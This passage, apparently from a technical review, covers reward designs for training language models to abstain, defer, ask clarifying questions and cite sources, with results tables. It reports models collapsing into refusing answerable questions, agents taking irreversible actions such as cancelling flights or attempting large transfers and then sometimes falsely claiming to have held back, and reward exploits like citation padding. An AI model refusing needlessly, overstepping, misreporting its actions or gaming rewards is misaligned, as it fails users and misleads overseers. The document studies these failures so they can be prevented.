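A single run with the 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps. It answered about one time in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps, then partly recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The median probability of answering the easy questions returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused many questions it could answer. Before training, this model had abstained on about half of its answerable questions, so the collapse does not require an overconfident starting model.

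### When collapse happens, and why TruthRL avoided it

According to the theory, three conditions must all hold for a collapse:

- **Answering everything loses points.** The model's average accuracy on the training questions is below the answer threshold.
- **Questions share parameters.** Losses on hard questions can then reduce answering on easy ones.
- **Abstaining is a choice during training.** The model can avoid a question and so get no feedback on its answer.

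The tests do not show how often ordinary training meets these conditions. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions so that answering everything would lose points, and they used only Qwen2.5 models and short factual questions. They also forced the model to choose at the first token, whereas in ordinary training a model can reason first and abstain in its own words.

TruthRL avoided total refusal with a penalty of 1. Che and colleagues explain that GRPO does no harm by erasing the penalty at this setting, because the threshold is 50% with or without the erasure. They also suggest that answering may have gained points on average in TruthRL's training data, especially with retrieved documents. The CRAG results fit this explanation, since Llama with documents gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones even before training.

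The explanation is less convincing for Llama without documents. Its answers had a negative average score across TruthRL's four tests, yet ternary training lowered its share of correct answers by only about one point. The same model, trained with the same reward, collapsed on NaturalQuestions when batches were small. A negative average score is therefore a warning sign of collapse but does not guarantee it. Batch size and the form of abstention may also matter.

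Newer models are less likely to lose points by answering everything, at least when the penalty is 1. In 2025, at least 33 of the more than 36 leading models on the original AA-Omniscience leaderboard scored below zero at that penalty, while Claude Fable 5.2 scores well above zero on the current version. A strong model could still lose points this way if the penalty were stricter or the training questions were harder.

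### KARL: rewarding abstention only when every attempt fails

KARL, the method from Gao and colleagues, always gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. The reward for abstaining depends on whether any response in the current group is correct. If one is, KARL treats the question as solvable and an abstention gets −1. Otherwise, it gets 1.

This reward has an answer threshold of about 20% in groups of eight. Suppose the other seven responses are all attempts, each with probability p of being correct. An abstention earns 1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, while an answer earns 1 with probability p. The expected rewards are equal when p = (1 − p)⁷, or p ≈ 0.20. If only three of the others are attempts, the threshold rises to 32%, because three attempts are less likely than seven to include a correct answer.

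A question that the model gets right one time in ten counts as solvable in 57% of groups of eight attempts. Abstaining on a question that counts as solvable gets a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer. Abstaining still gets a higher reward on average than answering, because there is a 48% chance that the other seven attempts in the group are all wrong. But a 20% threshold for answering is suitable only when a wrong answer does a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good.

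KARL also trains in two stages to avoid the abstention trap. In the first stage, half of the questions use an ordinary accuracy reward, which gives 0 to both abstentions and wrong answers. For those questions, groups without a correct answer therefore have no effect on training. In the second stage, all questions use the KARL reward.

| NaturalQuestions: correct / abstained / wrong | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
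|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% / 6.0% / 55.3% | 23.0% / 32.5% / 44.5% |
| Accuracy reward | 56.3% / 0.0% / 43.7% | 37.0% / 0.0% / 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% / 53.6% / 11.5% | 11.9% / 83.0% / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 40.6% / 16.7% | 26.3% / 49.5% / 24.2% |

Gao and colleagues emphasise that KARL raises Llama's accuracy by four points and cuts wrong answers by 38.6 points compared with the untrained model. Compared with accuracy training, KARL gives 13.6 points fewer correct answers and 27 points fewer wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good.

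KARL gives more correct answers than the ternary reward, but also more wrong ones. For Llama, it scores higher when the penalty for wrong answers is below 1.5, and for Qwen only when it is below 0.75. At a penalty of 1, Qwen scores 6.8 on NaturalQuestions with the ternary reward and 2.1 with KARL. On the three other tests, which cover trivia, biomedicine and school science, KARL scores higher at that penalty for both models.

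The first stage needs some reward for abstaining. When Gao and colleagues used only the accuracy reward in that stage, Llama stopped abstaining, which left the second stage with no abstentions to reinforce. Skipping the first stage had the opposite effect, producing 50.0% abstentions and 36.0% correct answers. Using only the first stage produced 50.6% correct answers but 31.4% wrong ones. Splitting training evenly between the stages gave the best score at a penalty of 1.

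### TIAR: adjusting abstention after normalisation

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ternary reward, calculates the usual GRPO advantages, and then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention, where p̂ is the share of the group's answers that were correct. With five correct answers, two wrong ones and an abstention, p̂ is 0.71 and the adjustment lowers the abstention's advantage from −0.44 to −0.87. The adjustment is zero when half the answers are correct, so the threshold stays at 50%.

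Raising the reward for abstaining on hard questions also raises the group's mean reward, which lowers the advantage of a correct answer. When Pan and colleagues tried this, average accuracy fell from 67.1% to 66.3%. Adding the adjustment after the advantages are computed leaves the advantages of correct and wrong answers unchanged.

TIAR beat the ternary reward on abstention in 17 of 31 test sets and on accuracy in 11 of 24. With one run per model, results this evenly split could easily be chance. TIAR may also make the abstention trap worse. In a group of seven abstentions and one wrong answer, p̂ is 0, so each abstention's advantage rises from 0.38 to 1.38. Training lasted only 20 steps on 656 questions, which is too little to show that the method prevents collapse in longer runs.

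### AWA-RL: setting the reward from past accuracy

*To Answer or to Abstain* proposes a remedy called AWA-RL, which estimates in advance the rate p at which the model answers each question correctly. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention 1 − p^γ. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and lowering it reduces the reward for abstaining. Abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering when 1 − p^γ is greater than p. This happens when p is below 50% at γ = 1, and below about 24.5% at γ = 0.2.

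The reward for abstaining also depends on the whole batch. It falls, to as low as −1, if the model abstains more often than its earlier success rates predict, and rises if the model abstains too rarely. This penalty has to take effect before the model refuses everything, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every response in a group abstains and earns the same −1.

The next table shows results for a model that first learned to search from 5,000 examples. The results are averages over three tests that require combining facts. The last two columns show the results rescored with penalties of 1 and one third, which match thresholds of 50% and 25%.

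| Courage factor γ | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 29.9 | 40.5 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.4 | 41.4 |
| 0.25 | 28% | 50.9% | 22.5% | 26.6% | 24.3 | 42.0 |
| 0.2 | 24.5% | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% | 25.0 | 43.6 |
| 0.125 | 19% | 54.5% | 12.5% | 33.0% | 21.5 | 43.5 |
| 0 (no reward for abstaining) | 0% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% | 11.6 | 40.7 |

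The thresholds predict the best settings well. γ = 1 scores highest at a penalty of 1, and γ = 0.2 scores highest at a penalty of one third. Zhang and colleagues recommend 0.2, based on a measure that combines accuracy with the share of answers that are correct. A higher γ suits a developer who wants a stricter model.

A fixed reward for abstaining worked about as well as AWA-RL when the penalty for errors was high. At a penalty of 1, the model that had first learned to search scored 29.7 with a fixed reward of 0.6, almost the same as the best AWA-RL model. At a penalty of one third, however, no fixed reward led to a score above 40.7. AWA-RL also prevented the collapse in the model that had not first learned to search. With γ = 0.2, that model got 45.9% of questions right and abstained on 24.6%.

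The estimates can go out of date as the model learns. At γ = 0.2, abstaining on a question with an initial success rate of 5% gives a reward of 0.45. If training raises the success rate to 40%, abstaining still gives a higher reward than answering, even though 40% is above the intended threshold of 24.5%.

### UCPO: separating abstentions from answers

*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same fixed reward for abstaining can be too high for one model and too low for another. When the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and at least 0.5 for expressing uncertainty, Llama 3.1 8B expressed uncertainty on 100% of difficult mathematics problems during training. Qwen3 8B, which solved most of the same problems, almost never did.

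UCPO compares correct and wrong answers only with each other. It then sets an abstention's advantage to a multiple of the advantage of a correct answer. If r, w and u are the shares of correct, wrong and uncertain responses in the group, the multiplier is

[w / (u + w)] × (1 − u) − [r / (r + w)] × u

The first term encourages abstention when many responses are wrong, and the second discourages it when the model abstains often but is usually right when it answers. The multiplier is 0.73 with one correct answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, and −0.35 with two correct answers, one wrong one and five abstentions.

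The abstention rate at which the formula's multiplier reaches zero varies with the share of answers that are correct. It is about 44% on a question where half the answers are correct and about 22% where 90% are. Training would therefore encourage some abstention even on questions the model nearly always gets right. UCPO also averages the multiplier with that of the rest of the batch, so these rates are approximate.

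UCPO drops any group that doesn't contain both a correct and a wrong answer. This removes the groups that cause the abstention trap, but also the groups for questions the model never gets right, where abstention is most useful. The model can learn to abstain on those questions only indirectly, from questions it sometimes gets right.

UCPO kept Llama from refusing every mathematics question, with little loss of accuracy. Llama answered 19.0% correctly, compared with 20.0% after accuracy training and about 6% with a fixed reward of 0.5 for uncertainty. But with UCPO it still answered 42.0% wrongly, more than twice the share it answered correctly. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it answered 11% correctly and 20% wrongly and abstained on the rest. Without UCPO's changing multiplier, Llama abstained about 80% of the time on both mathematics and general knowledge.

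The next table compares three of the methods against training that rewarded only correct answers. The last column gives the break-even penalty, above which the method is worth the loss in accuracy.

| Method and test | Correct: accuracy reward → method | Wrong: accuracy reward → method | Break-even penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KARL, Llama, NaturalQuestions | 56.3% → 42.7% | 43.7% → 16.7% | 0.50 |
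| AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, Qwen2.5, search questions | 55.2% → 52.9% | 43.6% → 27.9% | 0.15 |
| UCPO, Llama, mathematics | 20.0% → 19.0% | 79.9% → 42.0% | 0.03 |
| UCPO, Llama, MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 71.2% → 60.1% | 28.8% → 14.0% | 0.75 |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods. UCPO's break-even penalty alone ranges from 0.03 to 0.75, mainly because Llama got most of the math problems wrong and so lost few correct answers by abstaining on them.

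### Making the model answer every question

To prevent blanket refusal, Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report its confidence, and a separate program withholds low-confidence answers when people use the model. Every response in training can then be marked right or wrong, so the model cannot avoid feedback by refusing.

The reward is close to RLCR's but gives correctness twice the weight, so progress on hard questions increases the reward more. Raising the chance of a correct answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.0575 to the average reward, compared with 0.0075 under RLCR. The Brier score must also apply at every confidence level. When Che and colleagues stopped scoring confidence below 75% in a simulation, the model's confidence stuck at 74.99% because nothing pushed it lower.

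The first comparison of the approaches was a simulation with a penalty of 4.5. Under the most favourable conditions, the ideal policy answered 46.9% of questions. The model that reported its confidence answered 44.2%, and the one that could abstain during training answered none.

They then trained the two Qwen models on mixes of easy and hard questions like those that had caused the collapse. At the 82% threshold, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage of the easy questions rose from 47% to 78–81% across three runs. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05. Some of the accuracy gain may come from memorising answers to the training questions over 8,000 steps.

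In these tests, a small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state after the model had processed the question. A model trained with RLCR instead writes out its confidence.

This remedy also moves the safeguard outside the model. The model always answers, so a company that leaves out the program or sets the threshold too low will show users the model's guesses. A developer who wants the model to say "I don't know" on its own still has to train it directly to abstain and watch for a collapse into refusing everything.

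### Warning signs in the training logs

The average reward can make a collapse look like progress. In the mix of easy and hard questions described above, it would start at about −2.3 and rise towards 0 as the model stopped answering. Che and colleagues calculate that without GRPO's division, the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training steps, so the reward curve rises smoothly and flattens, as it does in a successful run. A model that has learned which questions to answer should score above 0, so an average reward that rises towards 0 from below while coverage falls is a sign of collapse.

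Developers should log coverage separately for easy and hard questions. They may want it to fall on the hard ones, but an overall figure could hide a fall on the easy ones. A set of questions that the model reliably answered before training works well for checking the easy ones. If the model begins to abstain on them, the developer can force it to answer. If those answers are still correct, training has made the model abstain more often without removing its knowledge.

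Another sign is a growing share of groups in which every response abstains. If the model answers one time in 1,000, 99.2% of groups of eight contain no answer. Larger groups help only partly, since 77% of groups of 256 would still contain none. As these groups become more common, the training updates shrink towards zero, which a developer could mistake for a sign that the model has finished learning.

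These checks need to run from the first training steps, because in one of the three runs with the smaller Qwen model, the collapse was complete before the first measurement period for the average reward ended. A developer who catches the collapse early can return to a version saved before it began and change the reward or the mix of questions. Adding easier questions raises the average score for answering, but with too many, the model would gain little from learning to abstain.

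## Deferral that passes the question on

A model that withholds a wrong answer still leaves the user's question unanswered. Someone who asks what PGGB stands for and gets "I don't know" has to start again elsewhere, without learning whether the abbreviation is obscure or has several meanings. Training can also reward the model for saying what is missing, asking the user a question, or sending the problem to a stronger model or a person. These all take somebody's time or money, so the reward has to account for this too.

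### Naming what is missing

*Abstain-R1* gives a larger reward when a refusal identifies what is missing. For example, one question asks for x² + y, given that x is positive and cos(arctan(x)) = x, but never defines y. A model that abstains receives 0.3 if it gives an irrelevant reason and the full point if it points out that y is undefined. A small language model grades the explanation by comparing it with a reference. The researchers chose a strict grader because a lenient one is easier to exploit, and they scored the finished model with a stronger judge, o4-mini.

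Qwen2.5 3B was first trained to imitate about 4,600 worked examples from DeepSeek-V3, then trained with GRPO on questions of which about 30% were unanswerable. The table compares the resulting model with versions that skipped part of this training.

| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
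| Imitation only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Both, no points for explaining | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| Both, with points for explaining | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, for comparison | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

The trained model correctly explained more of the unanswerable questions than the far larger DeepSeek-R1. The reward for explaining added only about five percentage points to this result. Imitation mattered more, and five examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's rate of correct explanations from 0.6% to 44.4%.

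Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%, and the researchers conclude that the training preserves performance on them. However, a version trained without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to refuse lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points. The finished model refuses one answerable question in five. An explanation makes such a refusal less harmful, because a user who reads that a fact is missing can point to the sentence that contains it.

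### When a hand-over is worth its cost

The theory of handing over comes from research on classifiers. Chow's rule charges the same amount for every rejected case, but a rejected case usually goes to someone who also makes mistakes. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should make the prediction despite its doubts. They call their alternative learning to defer. It minimises the loss of the whole system:

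total loss = Σ [(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (helper's loss + cost of asking)]

Here s is 1 if the model hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't. Chow's rule is the special case in which the helper's loss is constant.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, worked out the best policy when all mistakes are equally bad. If p is the model's chance of being right, h the helper's chance and c the cost of asking, the model should hand over when

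h − c > p

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model is right 70% of the time and the helper 90%. If the penalty for asking the helper is 0.1, handing the question over has an expected score of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for answering, so the model should hand it over. If the penalty is 0.3, the expected score for handing over falls to 0.6, and the model should answer.

A penalty λ for wrong answers makes help more valuable, so handing over the question is better than answering it when (1 + λ)(h − p) > c.

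| Penalty λ | Model answers | Helper answers, cost 0.1 | Helper answers, cost 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

At a penalty of 3, a model that can only answer or abstain should abstain, which scores 0. If it can also defer to a helper, it can score 0.30 even after the larger deduction for deferring.

Mozannar and Sontag train a classifier this way by adding "hand over" to its possible labels. The loss is −ln of the probability the classifier gives the true label, plus −ln of the probability it gives "hand over" whenever the helper was right. At the optimum, each ordinary label's probability is proportional to its chance of being right, and the probability of "hand over" is proportional, by the same factor, to the helper's chance of being right. In the example, the best label gets 0.7/1.9, or 37%, and "hand over" gets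 0.9/1.9, or 47%, so the classifier hands over.

They also show why the classifier and the hand-over rule should be trained together. A small classifier cannot fit every kind of case, so it does best by specialising in those the helper gets wrong. If it first learns to be accurate on average and only then learns when to defer, it may be mediocre on every kind of case. However, the rule depends on a particular helper's strengths, so a hospital that changes its doctors may need to retrain it.

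### Passing puzzles down a chain of models

Mohamadi and colleagues used other copies of the same small model as helpers. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In each puzzle, the model has to work out who is a knight and who is a knave from what five to seven inhabitants say. Mohamadi and colleagues used the ternary reward in a method they call reinforced hesitation, and trained a separate copy at each penalty: 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

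The copy trained at a penalty of 1 abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones. The copy trained at a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything. The copy trained at 10 was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles by step 80 but later dropped to about 10%, so an early surge in abstaining is not always permanent.

The researchers then arranged five copies in a chain, starting with the one trained at a penalty of 10 and ending with the one trained at 0. Each copy either solved the puzzle or passed it on. They compared the chain with majority voting, which samples many solutions from one model and returns the most common, and with asking one model again each time it abstains.

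| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0, single attempt | 85% | about 0% | 14.5% | 1 |
| Penalty 0, majority vote | 88% | about 0% | 12% | 64 |
| Penalty 1, single attempt | 77.5% | 19.5% | at most 3% | 1 |
| Penalty 1, majority vote | 79.5% | 19% | at most 1.5% | 64 |
| Penalty 1, asked again after abstaining | 92.5% | 0.5% | about 7% | up to 64 |
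| Chain of five models | 88.1% | under 1% | 11.5% | 2.2 on average |

The chain is about as accurate as the better majority vote, so its advantage is that it costs less to run. It also loses much of the safety that the penalties added, because the last copy almost never abstains. Compared with the penalty-1 copy alone, the chain adds 10.6 correct solutions per 100 puzzles and at least 8.5 wrong ones, so it is worse than that copy if an error does more than about 1.25 times as much harm as a correct solution does good. Ending the chain with a person instead of the penalty-0 copy would suit uses that tolerate fewer errors.

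Asking the penalty-1 copy repeatedly gave the best accuracy, with fewer errors than the chain. Mohamadi and colleagues prefer the chain for its efficiency, but they compare its average of 2.2 attempts with the other method's maximum of 16 to 64. The average for repeated asking must be far below that maximum, since the penalty-1 copy solves about four fifths of the puzzles on the first attempt. Repetition probably helps because a new attempt can take a different line of reasoning. It is less promising for a fact such as a stranger's birthday, because a model asked the same question repeatedly may eventually guess.

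### Stopping partway through an answer

A model's chance of success changes as it works. In the example above, a model with a 70% chance should attempt the question itself when the penalty for getting help is 0.3, because handing the question over is worth 0.6. If a mistake in its reasoning then lowers its chance to 40%, it should stop and hand the question over.

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, turn this into a rule that the model should stop as soon as its estimated chance of a correct final answer falls below the value of the fallback. They prove that, if the estimates are perfect, the rule never does worse on average than always finishing. It can do worse than a rule that waits until a fixed point before deciding, because some solutions that look unpromising improve later.

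They trained a small network to estimate the chance of success from the model's internal activations, using finished solutions marked right or wrong. The network gives a new estimate after every token, or word fragment, that the model writes. The next table shows results on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, when the rule stopped 90% of attempts.

| Model | Accuracy when it always finishes | Accuracy of finished answers, best rule that decides at a fixed point | Accuracy of finished answers, stopping at any point |
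|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

These accuracies cover only the 10% of problems that each model finished. Per 100 problems, Phi-3 goes from 16 correct and 84 wrong answers to about 6 correct and 4 wrong. Qwen goes from 43 correct answers to 9, a heavy loss unless a helper takes over the other 90 problems.

On average, the rule stopped attempts in the first half of the solution. Compared with a rule that decides before the model starts, it saved 63% to 86% as much computation when both rules stopped a tenth of attempts, and 92% to 95% as much when both stopped nine tenths. An estimator trained on grade-school problems also worked well on the competition problems.

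The method is easiest to use with a target such as "stop 10% of attempts", which needs only a correct ranking of the attempts. A developer who sets the threshold at the helper's actual value also needs well-calibrated estimates. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which studies hand-overs from a small model to a larger one in the middle of an answer, finds that calibration determines the cost there too. Davidov and colleagues also assume that the fallback is worth the same throughout, although a nearly finished solution may be worth completing even when its chance of success is modest.

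### Agents that act before they defer

Stopping late wastes computation when a model is solving a puzzle, but it can do lasting damage when the model is an agent that uses tools to book travel, send money or delete files. In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. One task in each pair is safe to complete. The other differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter or conflicting records, that should make the agent refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%.

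Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the safe tasks and held back correctly on 59.1% of the others. They did best when they lacked a suitable tool (67% of pairs) and worst when the evidence conflicted (28%). They were no more careful when a task would change something than when it only called for a report.

On the tasks that called for restraint, the agents behaved in four ways:

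- **They held back and said so** in 59.9% of runs.
- **They went ahead** in 19.7%.
- **They stopped without explaining why** in 17.8%, which does no direct damage but leaves the user uninformed.
- **They acted and then claimed to have held back** in 2.6%.

In one task, a user wants to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Seven models cancelled the flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account lacked the funds.

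In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared during the task, the agents had already seen it in a tool's output, so more information would not have helped. The last group also shows that a grader that reads only the final message is unsafe for training, because it would reward an agent for refusing after the money had gone. Liu and colleagues therefore check the record of tool calls as well as the message. They did not train any models, but a developer could use such pairs in a reward, since an agent that always acted or always refused would not earn full marks.

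### Needless questions and hand-overs

If asking carries no penalty, a model should always ask, because a truthful reply can't make a sensible answer worse. Likewise, if handing questions over carries no penalty, the model will hand over too many. A helper who is right 90% of the time would receive even the questions that the model gets right 89% of the time, and the model would get no feedback on its own answers to them. With a penalty of 0.1, the model keeps every question on which it is at least 80% accurate. The penalty also stops the model from passing on questions that are hard for everyone. For example, if the model has a 35% chance of being right and the helper has a 40% chance, handing over scores only 30% after the penalty.

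In *When to Ask, When to Answer*, Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested such a penalty on a shopping assistant. The user refers to an item such as "that jacket", and the assistant has to identify it. A correct choice scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and each question subtracts 0.1. With two possible jackets, guessing scores 0 on average, while asking a question that identifies the right one scores 0.9. With only one jacket, asking lowers the score from 1 to 0.9. A question is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct choice by more than five percentage points.

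Before training, Qwen2.5 7B asked a question in 51.9% of the cases that needed none, and failed to ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or help with something else. Its average score was 0.486, below the 0.584 it would have scored by never asking. After training to imitate a program that asked the right questions, it asked in every ambiguous case and in none of the others, and scored 0.938.

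Further training with GRPO did not improve on this. In one of five runs, the model stopped asking second questions, and by the end it answered after one question in 84% of the cases that needed more. GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same advantage, so it cannot credit a useful question and penalize a redundant one in the same conversation. A method that trained only a small component to choose between asking and answering scored 0.940. That choice was unusually easy in this task, though, because the assistant saw a list of possible items, and the list had only one item when the request was unambiguous.

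Another approach rewards models for asking good questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed three to five pieces of essential information from each programming or database task and let agents ask a simulated person for them. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to ask. The researchers then trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that uncovered a missing piece, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final bonus equal to the share of missing pieces found.

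Under the first two terms alone, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. In a task with four gaps, the final bonus lowers this threshold to about 15%, so the reward allows many speculative questions. Even so, the trained model asked more relevant questions and found more gaps. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. But because every task had something missing, the experiment could not show whether the model would ask unnecessary questions when a user's instructions were complete.

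*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a question by how much the reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer before and after the reply, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the second estimate to the first. A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 80% gives a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that changes nothing gives 0. The copy is frozen so that the reward doesn't drift as the model changes.

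The penalty for asking a question can also depend on how much effort the user needs to answer it. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (2025) deducts 0.1 for a question that takes moderate effort and 0.5 for one that takes a lot, and adds 0.05 if all the questions are easy to answer.

If the penalty for consulting outside sources is too high, it discourages the model from seeking help it needs. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training small models to consult outside sources with penalties of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and warns that a very large penalty can cause training to suppress some successful attempts.

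With GRPO, even a tiny penalty for using a helper can have a large effect. If all eight responses to a question are correct and two of them used a helper, dividing by the standard deviation gives those two an advantage of −1.73, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.2. This is useful if the model can reliably solve the problem alone, but the group may have been lucky. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time and the helper 90%. If each produces four of the eight responses, all eight are correct 16% of the time. Each of those groups trains the model away from using the helper, even though the helper raises accuracy by 0.2, far more than a penalty of 0.01.

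*RelayLLM* (2026) samples responses with and without help from a larger model. It uses different rewards for questions the small model can solve alone, questions it can solve only with the larger model, and questions neither can solve. This avoids penalizing all requests for help equally.

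## Building a reward for citations

To reward a model for good citations, a grader has to compare claims with their sources in thousands of answers during training. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) published a complete reward of this kind in *DR Tulu* and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long answers. The model cites by wrapping a claim in a tag with the ID of a snippet, a short passage from its search results.

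### DR Tulu's reward, step by step

The grader splits the answer into claims and lists the snippets the model cites for each. A judge model then gives every claim two scores.

Recall measures whether a claim has the support it needs. If the claim has citations, the judge reads all the cited snippets together and gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If the claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. It scores 0 if it does, as factual claims usually do, and 1 if it doesn't, as with a transition or a summary.

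Precision measures whether the cited snippets are relevant to the claim, and is either 1 or 0. A claim without citations gets 1, because it cites nothing irrelevant. The grader combines the two scores into their harmonic mean, called F1:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

If both are 0, so is F1. The reward for the whole answer is

0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that exist

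The second part is the format term. An ID counts as existing only if it belongs to a snippet that the model's searches returned, so a real page that the model never retrieved counts as invented. An answer with no citations gets 0 for this term.

Suppose a model explains why penguins and polar bears never meet, in four claims.

| Claim | Citation | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins live in the Southern Hemisphere | A page that says so | 1 | 1 | 1 |
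| They are flightless, swim well and eat krill | A page that covers everything except krill | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Polar bears hunt seals on sea ice | None, though the claim needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Polar bears live in the Arctic | A page about air fares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average F1 is 0.417. All three cited IDs exist, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.417 + 0.4 = 0.65. The next table gives the reward after various changes to this answer.

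| Change | Reward |
|---|---|
| Cite a supporting page for the seal claim | 0.80 |
| Remove the citation to the page about air fares | 0.65 |
| Replace that citation with an invented ID | 0.52 |
| Split the first claim into three, each with full support | 0.77 |
| Delete the two claims that scored 0 | 0.90 |
| Point all three citations at irrelevant pages | 0.40 |
| Remove all the citations | 0.00 |

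The reward encourages the model to find a source for the seal claim and discourages it from inventing one. But it gives 0.40 to an answer whose citations are all irrelevant, as long as the cited pages exist. That is large compared with the maximum of 0.60 for an honest "I don't know" with no citation.

Removing the irrelevant citation changes nothing, because the precision score has almost no effect. If the judge finds full or partial support, the snippets must be relevant, so precision is 1. If it finds no support, F1 is 0 regardless of precision. In practice, the formula gives 1 for full support, 0.67 for partial support and 0 for none.

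Deleting an answer's weak claims raises the citation reward more than supporting one of them does, so training also needs a reward for what the answer covers. DR Tulu's main reward scores answers against a list of criteria for each question, which a language model writes after searching the web and updates during training. An answer that drops half its content should lose points on these criteria.

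### DeepRubric's extra conditions

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward for another 8-billion-parameter research model. They kept the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 but made the format term more demanding:

format = v × m × (0.7 + 0.1 × d + 0.2 × n)

Here v is the share of cited IDs that exist, and m is the share of cited claims that are at least 18 characters and about four words long. The length requirement matters because the grader treats each tagged span as one claim, so the model sets the boundaries and could tag single words. d measures how evenly the citations are spread through the answer, and n is the number of distinct sources divided by six, capped at 1.

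If the citations in the penguin answer are evenly spread, its format term is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9 and its citation reward falls from 0.65 to 0.61. The model could regain the 0.04 by citing three more retrieved pages for claims that already have support, even if the pages add nothing.

The citation reward makes up a fifth of DeepRubric's total reward. The content criteria make up half, a check of the output format another fifth, and the number of searches the last tenth. Three padded citations would therefore add only 0.008 to the total, and a source for the seal claim would add about 0.03. GRPO can magnify such differences when the responses in a group are otherwise equally good, as it can with small penalties for asking a helper.

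### Why a reward for recall invites citing everything

If the grader measured only recall, the model could cite every page it had retrieved for every claim. Any claim that one of the pages supported would get full marks, and the model would not have to identify which page it was. The reader would have to search through all of them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on training models to write critiques of other models' responses, reports a similar problem. The reward measured how many of the points in a human critique also appeared in the model's. The model learned to write far too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. Adding precision to the reward helped until later in training, when the model began repeating identical critiques.

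DR Tulu's reward does not penalize adding useless citations to a well-supported claim, because the judge reads the cited snippets together. A claim with one good source and nine useless ones gets the same score as a claim with only the good one. The trained model did not obviously exploit this. On scientific questions it gave about 36 citations per answer, compared with 61 for Ai2 ScholarQA, a system built on Claude Sonnet that writes answers of similar length. Shao and colleagues mention another exploit, copying retrieved text word for word, which their changing criteria can detect and penalize.

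A grader could instead remove each source in turn and check whether the others still support the claim. That takes many more calls to the judge, and two sources that each support the whole claim would both look unnecessary.

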